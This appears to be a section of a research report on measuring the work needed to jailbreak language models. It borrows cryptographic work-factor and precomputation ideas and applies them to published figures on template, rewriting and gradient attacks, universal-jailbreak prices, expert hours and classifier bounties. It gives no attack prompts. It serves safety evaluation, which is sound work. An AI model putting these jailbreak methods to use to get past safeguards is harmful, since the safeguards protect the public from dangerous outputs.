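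Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to supply a budget. They credit an agreed budget with much of the progress on image classifiers, though they add that it held back work on other kinds of rules. Their budget limits how unusual a prompt may look, based on how often each token (a word or part of a word) follows the one before it in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. For eight tokens in a row, with p₁ to p₇ as the probabilities of the seven neighbouring pairs, the perplexity is

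(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇))^(1/7)

A prompt is allowed if the typical probability of a pair stays above one in 38,276 everywhere in the prompt. This limit was chosen so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text would pass.

Adapting the strongest attack in the study to the rule reduced its average success rate across ten models only from 89 to 82 percent. Under a stricter limit that would reject 5 percent of ordinary text, the attack had trouble exceeding 25 percent on Llama 2 7B. The limit rejected 0.3 percent of a set of English requests, but 69 percent of the same requests in Finnish and none in Korean.

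Requiring a prompt to be fluent restricts an attacker less than requiring changes to a picture to be small. A picture changed within a small budget still shows the same thing, whereas a fluent prompt can contain any request, including a plain-English request for something forbidden. The fluency rule excludes the gibberish that some of the strongest automated attacks produce, but it allows persuasion and role-play.

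Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with an older kind that uses the language model itself to judge fluency. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted attack succeeded on 62 percent of 50 requests with either filter, but the median computation was 4.5 times as high with the older one. They call this a false sense of robustness, because the model is as vulnerable as before and the attack only takes more computation. A cryptographer would count that extra computation as security, and 4.5 times the work is 2.2 more bits. Which view is right depends on whether someone can find an attack that takes less work. Earlier tests of the older filters had reported few successful attacks, and Boreiko and colleagues reached a 62 percent success rate by adapting a stronger attack.

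## Which attacker operations have to be counted?

Boreiko and colleagues measured an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Other studies have counted gradient steps, queries or conversation turns. Cryptographers don't all use the same unit either, so a work factor means little unless its unit is stated.

### How cryptographers choose a unit

The obvious unit for a cipher is one trial of a key, which gives AES-128 its 128 bits. But some attacks never try a key, so NIST needed a smaller unit to compare them with key search. In its 2016 call for quantum-resistant algorithms, NIST counted logic gates, the elementary operations of a digital circuit, and equated an AES-128 key search with about 2¹⁴³ of them. One trial therefore takes about 2¹⁵, or 33,000, gates. The figure for AES-128 rises from 128 to 143 bits only because the unit is smaller.

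Gates don't settle the matter, because an attack may also need a great deal of memory. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, compared three ways to measure the cost of an attack:

- The RAM metric adds a program's running time to its length. It assumes a computer that can fetch any stored item quickly, however large the memory.
- The NAND metric counts the gates in a circuit that carries out the whole computation.
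- The AT metric multiplies the area of a chip by the time it runs.

A single lookup in a table of 2⁴⁰ entries takes about one step in the RAM metric but at least roughly 2⁴⁰ gates in the NAND metric, because the circuit must be able to reach every entry. The two counts are nearly equal if the attack makes 2⁴⁰ lookups at once, since a circuit can sort all the requests together with the table.

The AT metric is closest to what an attacker would pay for hardware. Memory takes up chip area, so a chip that mostly stores data has less room for circuits that test keys. Bernstein and Lange compared an Intel processor, which had 2.27 billion transistors and 64 units for adding numbers, with an NVIDIA graphics chip, which had 3.5 billion transistors and 1,536 such units. The metric also assigns the same cost to two chips running for one hour as to one chip running for two hours, so it neither favors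 nor penalizes parallel work.

### What an attack on a model uses up

An attack on a classifier or language model can use several resources, and each has its own natural unit.

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | One run of the model on an input | The size of the model and the length of the input |
| Gradient step | A forward pass and a backward pass, about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone | Any work done without the weights |
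| Query | One request to the model under attack | Everything the attacker does between requests |
| Helper or judge call | One run of another model that writes prompts or checks answers | The risk of each request to the target |
| FLOP | The arithmetic in all of the above | Memory, human effort and the risk of getting caught |
| Hour of human work | Inventing prompts and reading answers | Differences in skill |
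| Dollar | Anything with a market price | Anything without one, and changes in price |

Anyone who knows the size of each model and the length of each text can convert the first four units to FLOPs, but human hours can't be converted this way. An evaluator also has to decide whose work to count. Automated studies run a judge model to check every answer, but a real attacker might read the answers instead, which takes human time and almost no computation.

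### Counting floating-point operations

*Risk Under Pressure* compares three very different jailbreak attacks by counting the FLOPs each one uses. It uses FLOPs rather than running time because the same attack's running time can vary greatly with hardware and software.

They start from a standard approximation. A model with N parameters that processes L tokens needs about 2NL FLOPs, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Let A be the cost of the target model's answer, J the cost of one judge call, H the cost of one call to a helper model, and P the cost of running the target model once over the attacker's prompt. Each is 2NL with its own N and L. One step of each attack then costs:

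| Attack | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Template attack, which puts the request into ready-made wording | A + J |
| Rewriting attack, in which a helper model rewords the request | A + J + H |
| Gradient attack, which needs the target's weights | A + J + 131P |

The 131 consists of 128 trial prompts and an allowance of three passes for the gradient.

Each attack had up to ten steps per request and stopped at its first success. For every step limit they tested, the researchers recorded the share of requests that had succeeded and the average FLOPs spent per request. Their main metric, compute to 50 percent risk, is the average FLOPs per request at the lowest step limit where at least half the requests succeeded. A second metric, average efficiency, measures the success an attacker gains per unit of compute.

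Four of the ten models are training stages of Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters (8B). The others are three sizes of Qwen2.5, a 4B version of Qwen3 with and without extra safety training, and an 8B version of Qwen3 that received only prompts optimised on another open model. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk on 200 harmful requests, in TFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs), with the base-2 logarithm of the FLOPs in brackets. Where an attack never reached 50 percent, the table gives its success rate after ten steps.

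| Model | Gradient | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 (45.8) | 11.2 (43.3) | 9.2 (43.1) |
| Tulu 3, fine-tuned on example answers | 31% | 42% | 52.4 (45.6) |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences (DPO) | 521.2 (48.9) | 79.9 (46.2) | 40.9 (45.2) |
| Tulu 3, then trained on checkable tasks | 503.6 (48.8) | 72.4 (46.0) | 25.7 (44.5) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (44.2) | 15.5 (43.8) | 8.2 (42.9) |
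| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (47.3) | 33.9 (44.9) | 13.4 (43.6) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (48.5) | 38.9 (45.1) | 22.8 (44.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 31.3 (44.8) | 21.2 (44.3) |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 (47.4) | 44.8 (45.3) | 24.5 (44.5) |
| Qwen3 8B, transferred prompts | 15% | not run | not run |

More training didn't always make a model harder to attack. Tulu 3 was most robust after the first round of fine-tuning and became less so in both later stages, with the template attack's success rate after ten steps rising from 50 to 67 and then 90 percent. Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B added 0.5 bits against the rewriting attack and 0.2 bits against the template attack, but it made the gradient attack easier. The researchers suggest this is because the model had trained on attacks in natural language, while the gradient attack produces text unlike anything in that training. Robustness also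 depended on the subject of the request. For the safety-trained model, the template attack needed about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime, a difference of 2.3 bits.

Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches 50 percent success. Neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached that level on the fine-tuned Tulu 3, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient. The researchers record such cases as infinite compute, which only means that the attack didn't reach 50 percent within ten steps. Boreiko and colleagues let the same gradient attack run for up to 500 steps.

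The absolute figures may not be accurate. At the text lengths given in the paper, one judge call would take about 29 TFLOPs, more than several entries in the table. Either the totals leave out part of the formula or the stated lengths are wrong. The rankings look more reliable, since they were nearly the same on a second set of 100 requests, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 on every metric.

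### Seven bits above an ordinary answer

A work factor of 2⁴⁸·⁹ FLOPs for the gradient attack on Tulu 3 DPO sounds substantial. But a language model does an enormous amount of arithmetic for any answer at all. An answer of 250 tokens from an 8B model takes about

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 250 = 4 × 10¹² FLOPs,

or 2⁴¹·⁹. The attack therefore costs about as much as 130 ordinary answers, which is only 7 bits more than normal use. A data-centre chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second could do all of it in about half a second at full speed.

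The security level should also come from the attack that takes the least work, which was the template attack on every model where all three attacks ran. Against Tulu 3 DPO, the template attack takes about as much work as generating ten ordinary answers, or 3.4 bits.

The same correction applies to AES, but it is much smaller. Of the 143 bits in NIST's gate count, 15 account for using the cipher once and the other 128 are the attacker's extra work. For Tulu 3 DPO under the gradient attack, using the model once accounts for 42 of the 49 bits.

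Absolute FLOPs can also make a larger model look more robust when it only takes more compute to run. The Toronto researchers report that the gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version, an increase of 4.3 bits. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, which accounts for 3.8 of those bits. The gradient attack used as much compute as about 80 ordinary answers from the smaller model, and 114 from the larger one. For the template attack, the equivalent number fell from about 33 answers to 6.5, partly because both models were tested with the same 8B judge, whose compute equals more answers from the smaller model.

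An attacker still has to perform the extra FLOPs, but dividing the attacker's compute by the compute needed for an ordinary answer shows how much work the defence adds. This ratio is close to a count of key trials for a cipher.

The same conversion applies to the figures from Boreiko and colleagues. Their strongest attack on Llama 2 7B without a fluency filter took a median of 3.42 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is 54.9 bits in absolute terms but 13.3 bits when measured in 250-token answers from the same model. They counted as if the model processed the whole prompt afresh each time. Ordinary software stores and reuses intermediate results, so a careful attacker would do less arithmetic.

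### Counting calls instead

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives two objections to adding up all of an attacker's operations in FLOPs. The first is that companies that run closed models generally don't disclose how much arithmetic an answer takes. The second is that a FLOP total doesn't distinguish between calls to the target model and calls to the attacker's own helper, which are subject to different limits.

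One of the tested attacks uses a helper model with 7 billion parameters to search for prompts. When limited to 20 target calls per request, the attack called the helper about 50 times on average. If the target used 350 billion parameters for each token, those 50 helper calls would take about as many FLOPs as one target call, for texts of equal length. But the attacker can run the helper privately as often as they like, while each target call counts against a rate limit and may help the operator detect the attacker and suspend the account.

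He and colleagues give every attack the same number of target calls and count helper calls separately. Refusals and blocked answers count as target calls, as do any calls the attack makes during warm-up. If one request returns several independently generated answers, each one counts.

They tested 11 attacks with up to 100 target calls per request, and the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the helper-based search led a simple attack that keeps submitting random variations by 60.5 to 43.5 percent after five calls. After 100 calls, the simple attack, which uses no helper, led by 96.0 to 91.5 percent.

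When target calls and helper calls are counted separately, one attack is clearly more efficient than another only if it uses no more of either and fewer of at least one. No helper-based attack used the fewest of both. The one that needed the fewest target calls, an average of 3.9 across five models, tended to use many helper calls. In 1997, Bellare and colleagues also kept two counts, setting separate limits on the time and queries available to attackers on encryption.

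Target calls are the better unit for a model that a company runs and monitors. They are less useful for an open model, because an attacker with a private copy has no rate limit and no account that can be suspended. That attacker is limited mainly by computation or money.

He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the length of the texts, the price of access and the human work of writing templates. In their tests, a set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on 90.7 percent of requests on average across five models. The attacker tries at most eight templates per request, so the attack needs no more than 3 bits of target calls, not counting the work of writing the templates.

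### Attacks that somebody has already found

Boreiko and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that uses zero FLOPs. More sophisticated attacks, including the strongest one in their study, also start from prepared prompts, so their FLOP counts leave out some of the work. Boreiko and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because developers are likely to block known prompts in newer models and the table would soon stop working.

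The results in *Fair ASR* only partly support the claim that newer models resist old attack templates. Eight templates from 2024 still succeeded on 89.5 and 83.5 percent of requests to two open models that OpenAI released in 2025. In a separate test with a different judge and different requests, they succeeded on 33 percent of requests to GPT-5 and 11 percent each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The change of test doesn't explain most of the drop, because the templates still succeeded on 86 and 76 percent of requests to the two open models in this test. Some newer models resist old templates much better, but a third of requests is still a lot for an attack that takes no effort to find. Developers also can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

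Cryptographers use the term "precomputation" for work that an attacker does once, before the attack. They ran into the same problem when they defined concrete security. An early definition, from 1994, counted only the attacker's running time. Later definitions also counted the length of the attacker's program, which was meant to rule out attacks that look up the key in a huge table.

Bernstein and Lange showed that counting an attack's program length and running time isn't enough. They considered an attack on AES-128 that uses about 2⁴³ tables, each with 2⁴³ entries. Each entry represents a chain of about 2⁴³ keys, so the program is far shorter than a full list of keys, and running it takes about 2⁸⁶ steps. By the standard definition, AES-128 therefore has about 86 bits of security, not 128. But preparing the tables takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, as many as trying every key, and the definition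 doesn't count them.

Other schemes lose different amounts. The widely used elliptic curve P-256 also falls from 128 bits to about 86, after a precomputation of about 2¹⁷⁰ operations. RSA with 3,072-bit keys falls only to about 125. Bernstein and Lange were criticizing the definition, and they stressed that these attacks don't endanger users, because finding them would take more work than the ordinary attacks do.

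*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) describes a purer case. A hash function has fewer possible fingerprints than there are files, so two different files must share one, and a short, fast program that prints such a pair must exist. For a good hash function, nobody knows how to write that program, and this is all cryptographers can mean when they say that matching pairs are hard to find. The program mentioned earlier that prints a classifier's adversarial example raises the same difficulty.

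Spreading the work of precomputation over many targets hardly helps an attacker against ciphers. Bernstein and Lange considered using the P-256 attack on 2⁴⁰ keys. The precomputation would still take 2¹³⁰ operations per key, more than breaking each key in the ordinary way.

Reusing a universal jailbreak can greatly reduce the average work per request. Suppose that finding one takes 2²⁰ queries, about a million, and that it then works with one query per request. If the person who found it uses it only once, the work is about 20 bits. If people use it on a million requests, the average is about two queries each, or 1 bit. Anyone who copies it from a website needs one query, or 0 bits. Leaving the search out of the count is therefore accurate for everyone except the person who found the jailbreak, but it is a mistake for AES, where nobody can complete the search.

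### Charging for the search

Bernstein and Lange considered several repairs to the definition and recommended two, one of which was to measure attacks by chip area multiplied by time. A table of 2⁴³ entries takes up about 2⁴³ units of area and takes about 2⁴³ units of time to use, so the product is about 2⁸⁶. The table covers about 2⁸⁶ keys, so the attacker does no better than by trying those keys one by one. Under this measure, precomputation has no advantage except in attacks with a very small chance of success, below about 2⁻³² for a single AES-128 key.

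This repair barely helps with a model, because the data an attacker needs can fit on a phone. A jailbreak prompt may be no longer than a page, and the table of adversarial examples for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, described earlier, would need about 31 megabytes.

The other recommendation, which is more useful here, is to count an attack only if a small program could produce it with limited computing resources. The limit is essential because even a short program can produce the AES tables if it runs for long enough. Bernstein and Lange argued that the limit is realistic, since people find real attacks, and people are "rather small chips by cryptanalytic standards". They conceded that people may also build larger machines to search for attacks, and accounting for this would require a chain of such programs.

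They rejected counting gates because the precomputed attacks make their lookups in large batches, which a circuit can handle efficiently. They also rejected returning to infinite families of schemes, because that would leave no way to define the strength of AES itself.

Rogaway's remedy keeps the definition but changes what a reduction has to prove. The usual theorem states that if a fast attack on a protocol exists, then a fast program that finds two files with the same fingerprint exists. For a fixed hash function, this is trivially true, because such a program exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway would instead give an explicit way to convert the attack into such a program, so that anyone who knows how to break the protocol can find such a pair. A similar theorem for a classifier would need an explicit way to turn any successful attack into a solution to a problem that people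 have failed to solve.

Ignoring the work of precomputation can lead a defender to strengthen the wrong part of a system. Bernstein and Lange call it a fallacy to think this omission is safe because it can only make an attack look easier than it is. They describe a user of DSA, a signature scheme, who can barely handle its standard sizes of 3,072 and 256 bits for two numbers. Because the standard definition ignores precomputation, the smaller number looks like the weak point. The user enlarges it to about 330 bits and compensates by cutting the larger one to about 2,705, which leaves the scheme several bits weaker against real attackers. A developer could make the same mistake by blocking every published jailbreak, because those are measured as taking no work, while doing nothing to make new ones harder to find.

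A useful report on a jailbreak would give the effort needed to find it separately from the effort needed for each use, along with the number of requests it works on. It would also include a date, because the effort needed to find a new attack depends on which attacks are already public.

### Time, skill and access in one score

Evaluators of ordinary security products have long had to combine resources that don't convert into each other. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating such products, uses a points table for *attack potential*, the effort an attacker needs to find and exploit a weakness. Version 3.1 of its evaluation manual gives these points:

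| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
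| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points. A total below 10 means an attacker needs only basic attack potential. The next levels are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24), and a total of 25 or more is beyond high.

Suppose an expert needs six weeks to find a universal jailbreak, using public information, an ordinary computer and easy access to the model. The score is 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access, a total of 14, which is moderate. If the operator detects the attempts and suspends accounts quickly enough to make access difficult, the total rises to 23, which is high. The model and the jailbreak haven't changed, and a count of FLOPs would not reflect the improvement.

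Unlike bits, the points don't increase by the same amount each time the attack time doubles. In this table, going from one week to two adds 1 point, from one month to two adds 3, and from two months to four adds 6. The scale also has no levels above 25 points, so it can't distinguish an attack that takes a team several years from a search for an AES key. It suits current models, whose measured work factors are small, better than it suits ciphers.

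The smart card version of the table also accounts for precomputation by scoring the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it on another card. The six-week jailbreak would then keep its high score for identification after publication. A layman who copies it in an afternoon would score only 1 point in the table above, for easy access.

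## What does it cost to break current language-model safeguards?

Researchers have measured the work of breaking commercial language models in dollars and in hours of human effort. The most systematic dollar figures are in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI published in July 2026. The figures in hours come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack its own safeguards. The two units leave out different parts of the attacker's work.

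### 1,500 ready-made attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 10⁸ ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500 by hand. None of the 1,500 could adapt to a model's replies. The targets were four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

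The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never complied, even when FAR.AI sent each request ten times. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so FAR.AI tested the candidates in three stages. A candidate could advance in one domain and drop out in another.

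| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A candidate that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The table below shows how many candidates were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Chosen by the expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
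| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, the expert's candidates produced 6 and 13 times as many universal jailbreaks as the random ones, roughly the tenfold gain that FAR.AI reports. The expert's pool was half the size, so the gain per candidate was 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Knowing which attacks tend to work therefore saved 3.6 and 4.7 bits of searching. The expert didn't tailor the candidates to any model, and they did best in the same domains as the random candidates, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

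### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would pay in query fees to find one universal jailbreak. This attacker goes through the pool in random order and tries each candidate on eight requests. If at least half of them work, the attacker runs the candidate up to 103 times in total to confirm that it is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

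c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × R

- c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the texts and the company's rates.
- 8 + 95s is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8, and the share s that passes the quick test gets 95 more.
- N / W is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through, where N is the size of the pool and W is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in it.
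- R is a correction for near-duplicates and is never below 1.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and a tenth of the candidates pass the quick test. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, which costs about 88 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs about $44. Multiplying by 1.5 to correct for near-duplicates raises this to about $66.

FAR.AI includes R because ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, and it argues that a single weakness is harder to find than ten scattered ones. That is hard to justify for an attacker who draws candidates at random, who needs the same number of draws on average to hit one of ten working candidates in a pool of a thousand, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction would make more sense as a measure of how many separate fixes the developer needs.

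An attacker needs 103 confirmation runs to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and one that only just reaches 75 percent. If FAR.AI raises the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60 to 90 percent, the number of runs falls from about 142 to 25, and the estimated price falls too, even though a more reliable jailbreak ought to be harder to find. Part of the price is therefore the cost of confirming that the jailbreak meets the threshold, and an attacker who accepts some doubt would pay less.

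### Seven bits between the models

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

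The upper figure of $14,200 is 139 times the lower figure of $102, a difference of 7.1 bits. The actual gap could be larger, since $14,200 is a minimum. The 7.1 bits describe a difference between models, not a security level, because a dollar buys a different number of operations from each company.

The price also depends on how the attacker tests candidates. An attacker who skips the quick test and runs every candidate 103 times would pay 5 to 11 times as much, which adds 2.2 to 3.4 bits. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried.

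FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for its cyber domain. Each is an average, FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The same model is weaker by both methods, but Grok 4.5's weakest domain depends on the method used. Cyber is its cheapest domain to break by the average, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the formula. A price for a single domain is therefore accurate only to within a few bits.

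Biology was the only domain where no attack worked on any of the four models. The companies' systems blocked between 81 and 100 percent of plain biological requests before the model began to answer, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked almost nothing in the other domains. Such blocking isn't enough by itself, since 39 percent of plain chemical requests to Grok 4.5 were also blocked this way, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break under the formula.

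### Where "over $14,200" comes from

When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. FAR.AI then replaces W with 3, using a statistical rule of thumb. If none of n random candidates work, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in n of all such candidates would. After 1,000 failures, for example, the share of candidates that work is probably below 0.3 percent, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one.

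The floor evidently reflects the test and not the individual models. It grows with the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many candidates and again found nothing, the floor for the same model would have been about $142,000, which is 3.3 bits higher. The *AI Security Leaderboard* also lists the same $14,200 in all 12 places where nothing worked, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt.

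It also assumes that the attacker keeps drawing from this pool. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work where fixed ones fail. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one.

Other people have broken both of the stronger models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a recent jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best-tested models still break reliably under sustained automated attack. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 that month over a cyber jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July with the problem fixed, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions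 Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. None of this contradicts the $14,200 floor, which covers one pool of attacks in one week.

### What the automated graders missed

A language model graded every answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three. Nobody checked whether the details were correct.

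FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to test the graders, whose verdicts matched the staff's labels on 89 percent of them. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, and this rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6 percent. These false positives hardly matter here, because a universal jailbreak needs 54 successes out of 72.

Missed successes are a bigger problem. The graders overlooked 23.6 percent of the answers that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 76.4 percent, barely above the 75 percent threshold. In biology the graders missed a third, so a perfect jailbreak would score 67 percent and fail. The real effect is probably milder, because the labelled sample included many borderline answers, and the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, which shows that passing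 is possible. But the threshold is in practice stricter than 75 percent, so FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks and overestimated the prices. The missed successes also weaken the evidence that biology is so much better defended.

### Newer models

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover models available by mid-July 2026. For later models, most published results are success rates. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts (6.2 bits) for Astra and 18 (4.1 bits) for Neon. These figures are for single breaks, not universal jailbreaks.

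FAR.AI also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but did not estimate the price of breaking its safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4 percent under one reusable attack. At those rates, an attacker would need about one query per harmful answer with the attack and more than 300 without it.

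### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks were aimed at biological misuse. The institute puts the difference at about 40 times, or 5.3 bits, and expects a novice to take far longer. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the jailbroken models were nearly as accurate as similar ones without safeguards.

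Each of those times comes from one successful attack by one team. The testers had six more months of practice when they attacked the newer model, so its safeguards may have improved by more than a factor of 40.

Effort varied just as much within a single period. According to the summary of a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a difference of 4.9 bits. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Quoting only the biological figure could make a model look 30 times harder to break than it is for most other harmful requests.

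More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In a public competition between human attackers, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in its robustness. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters much more.

### Bounties for breaking Claude

Anthropic's main safeguard of this kind is a set of classifiers that monitor a conversation and stop it if they detect forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules, called a constitution. For the first large test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an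 unprotected model would give.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page reports that 183 active participants tried to break the classifiers over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours for the total. No participant found a universal jailbreak, although one report looked like one because a software error had let some text through after the classifier triggered.

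FAR.AI's rule for searches that find nothing also applies to hours of searching. If discoveries come at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours means, with 95 percent confidence, that a discovery takes at least 1,600 hours on average. This lower bound applies only to the prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than a company could accept in a product.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using eight questions and offering maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They call an attack high-risk if it gets at least half the normal detail on more than five questions. The universal jailbreaks in the table did so on all eight.

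| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attempts per find | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 (15.7 bits) | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 (16.8 bits) | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 (16.8 bits) | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 (17.6 bits) | None |

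The production version seems to be the strongest, 1.9 bits ahead of the oldest, but the evidence is thin because it rests on a single find. If the two versions were equally strong, the production version would still do this well by luck about one time in seven. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions for the last two versions, replacing half of the questions and giving participants sample questions with grading guides, which should have made attacks easier. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

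The production version also used about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier in the second row. Its designers made it robust without adding computation, which a longer key or a model that reasons for longer would require.

### Whose hours count?

The participant who found the high-risk attack on the production version reported 30 hours of work. All participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Either figure is a reasonable measure of how long the attack took, and the two differ by 5.9 bits.

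Cryptographers divide work by the chance of success. By that rule, the relevant figure is 1,736 hours, because it includes the work of everyone who tried and failed. The 30-hour figure covers only a person who succeeded. The averages of 27 and 100 hours for universal jailbreaks also cover only people who succeeded, so they understate the work a typical participant would need. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 7 hours is closer to the full work required, because its team has succeeded on every system, but its members are among the most practised attackers anywhere.

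The 198,000 attempts average about one every 30 seconds, which suggests that participants used scripts to send many of them. An hour of this work therefore includes both human thought and machine time.

The size of a reward is a poor estimate of what it costs to break a safeguard. If the prototype took 1,600 hours to break, the $15,000 reward would have paid less than $10 an hour, so skilled people had good reason to stop early. For 27 hours of work, a $25,000 reward pays more than $900 an hour. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence about attackers who want the forbidden answers and don't care about the money.

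### Can dollars and hours be compared?

FAR.AI's prices include query fees but not the labour of building the toolkit, collecting the building blocks or writing the requests. FAR.AI warns that the prices assume the use of its own tools and aren't market prices. The hours in Anthropic's tests count labour but not the cost of access to the model, which Anthropic covered for participants. A complete estimate would include both labour and access.

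Multiplying the hours by a wage doesn't solve this. At $100 an hour, 10 minutes of expert time costs $17 and 7 hours costs $700, which looks similar to the prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker can spend $700 on parallel queries in an afternoon, while one who lacks the expertise may not be able to hire it at any wage. FAR.AI's results show how much expertise matters, since one person's judgement about which attacks to try was worth about four bits.

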